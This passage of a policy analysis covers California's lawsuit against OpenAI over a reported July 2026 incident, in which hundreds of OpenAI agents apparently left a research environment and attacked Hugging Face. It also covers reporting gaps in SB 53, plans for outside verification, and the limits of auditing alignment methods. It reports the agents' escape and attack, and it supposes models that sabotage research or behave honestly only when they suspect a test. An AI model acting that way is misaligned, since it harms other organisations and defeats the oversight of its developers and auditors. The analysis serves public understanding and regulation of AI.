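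These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes how the state has presented them. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Pusateri described the incidents as misalignment, and said the company took it seriously and would keep working with the attorney general.

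The state's deception case depends on assurances that OpenAI chose to give. A company that had promised less about its monitoring would have given the state less to quote, although it could still face the nuisance claim. The complaint also suggests that officials may not learn much by asking companies for information. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If the attorney general has trouble getting a full list of past incidents, officials who ask about future alignment plans might not get a quick answer either.

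### Why the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported

The lawsuit grew out of a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the complaint, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which should have stayed inside a research environment, carried out the attack over about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

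This is close to what people usually mean by loss of control, but California did not require a report. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the breach to fall below SB 53's reporting threshold. The definition of a critical safety incident shows why:

| Kind of incident that developers must report | How the breach compares |
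|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, causing death or injury | No reported deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No reported harm near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported deaths or injuries |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

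The state could have tried to use the last category. Hundreds of agents working together outside their test environment, unnoticed by the company running them, might well show increased catastrophic risk. But escaping through a security flaw does not necessarily involve deceiving the developer, and OpenAI could have argued that the agents were simply completing a task in a way that nobody had blocked.

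The Code sets a lower threshold for reporting. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. A breach like this one would probably qualify, though a developer might argue that the duty doesn't cover an experimental model it has never put on the market. The developer must later add an analysis of the root cause, including any mitigations that failed or that the model got around. If a model attacked another company because its training rewarded finishing the task by any means, the developer should say so in that analysis. This would give the AI Office direct evidence about the developer's current alignment training, but the Office would still have to ask what the developer planned to use on more capable models.

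The gap in California's law is now widely recognised. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wants developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information. This definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but perhaps not a model that quietly sabotaged its own developer's research.

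### The plans for outside verification

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties, but it does not require an independent reviewer to check their frameworks. California has begun building a system of outside reviewers, which will not be ready for some time.

In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed legislation on certifying independent verification organisations (the subject of SB 813) and on standards for AI auditors (the subject of AB 1405). The verification organisations are supposed to have enough expertise to review AI systems for safety risks and recommend ways to address them. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application process for verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 to complete the groundwork for overseeing auditors.

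The order also asked the agency to study whether California should go further, and gave it until 16 November to send recommendations to the governor. The options included placing verification organisations inside the labs of all large developers and having them verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The order made none of this compulsory, and changing the duties in SB 53 would take new legislation.

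Some companies have voluntarily given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI systems. They publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

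These arrangements give outsiders far more than any framework could, but they are voluntary. A company with something to hide could refuse one or agree only to a narrow scope. Illinois will legally require audits from 2028, and those auditors would be harder to keep out, but an audit that checks only compliance might not mention a method that the law does not require B to have.

It may also be hard to find enough independent people to check the disclosures. Ziosi and colleagues, who want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, note that since contributing to their report, one writer has joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and regulators need people who understand the technology, but in such a small field an auditor may be reviewing the work of a former colleague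 or a future employer.

### What an auditor could establish about an alignment method

An auditor with good access could answer some questions about an alignment method much more confidently than others:

| Question | Evidence | Could an auditor answer it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have a method? | Interviews, research plans and spending on experiments | Yes, if the audit covers it |
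| Did the company use it on a particular model? | Training code and records | Yes |
| Did the reported tests give the reported results? | Original data and repeat tests | Yes |
| Does it work when the judges know less than the model, but specialists know the answer? | New tests with hidden errors | Largely |
| Will it work when no person knows the answer? | Mostly extrapolation from easier tests | No |

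To test Developer A's use of debate, for example, an auditor could hide security flaws in encryption software and ask programmers who know little about encryption to judge debates about it. Specialists would already know where the flaws were, so the auditor could count how many the judges found. Repeating the test with less experienced judges would show how quickly the method gets worse as the gap in knowledge widens.

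That would not work for the systems for which A developed the method, because nobody can prepare the list of right answers once a model knows more than every specialist. Formal mathematics offers a partial way around this, because a computer can check a proof that no person understands. An auditor could ask judges to decide, through debate, whether such a proof was sound, and then compare their verdict with the result of the computer check. Success would be evidence about supervising superhuman work. It might not carry over to business strategy or biological research, where no computer can check the answer, and Engels and colleagues found large differences even between simple games.

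Auditing is also harder if the model can recognise the audit. A model that argues honestly only when it suspects it is being tested would give A excellent results. The auditor could look for signs of this in the model's internal computations, but the techniques for doing so are still under development.

An auditor could confirm that A applied its method and could measure how well it worked up to the limits of human expertise, but could not certify that it would work beyond those limits. Audits can still help tell A and B apart, because whether a company has a method at all is among the easiest things in the table to check. An evaluator at B could ask the head of research which technique the company would use on a model that its staff could not supervise, and then ask to see the experiments.

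The evaluator's terms would determine whether anyone outside B learns the answer. Anthropic gave METR access but still redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. B could let an evaluator assess its current monitors but exclude its research plans. One option in Newsom's order could make that exclusion harder. Verification organisations would check frameworks against standards they consider adequate, so they could refuse to approve a framework that did not say how the developer would align models its staff cannot supervise. B would then have to give the verifier an answer, even if the public never saw it.
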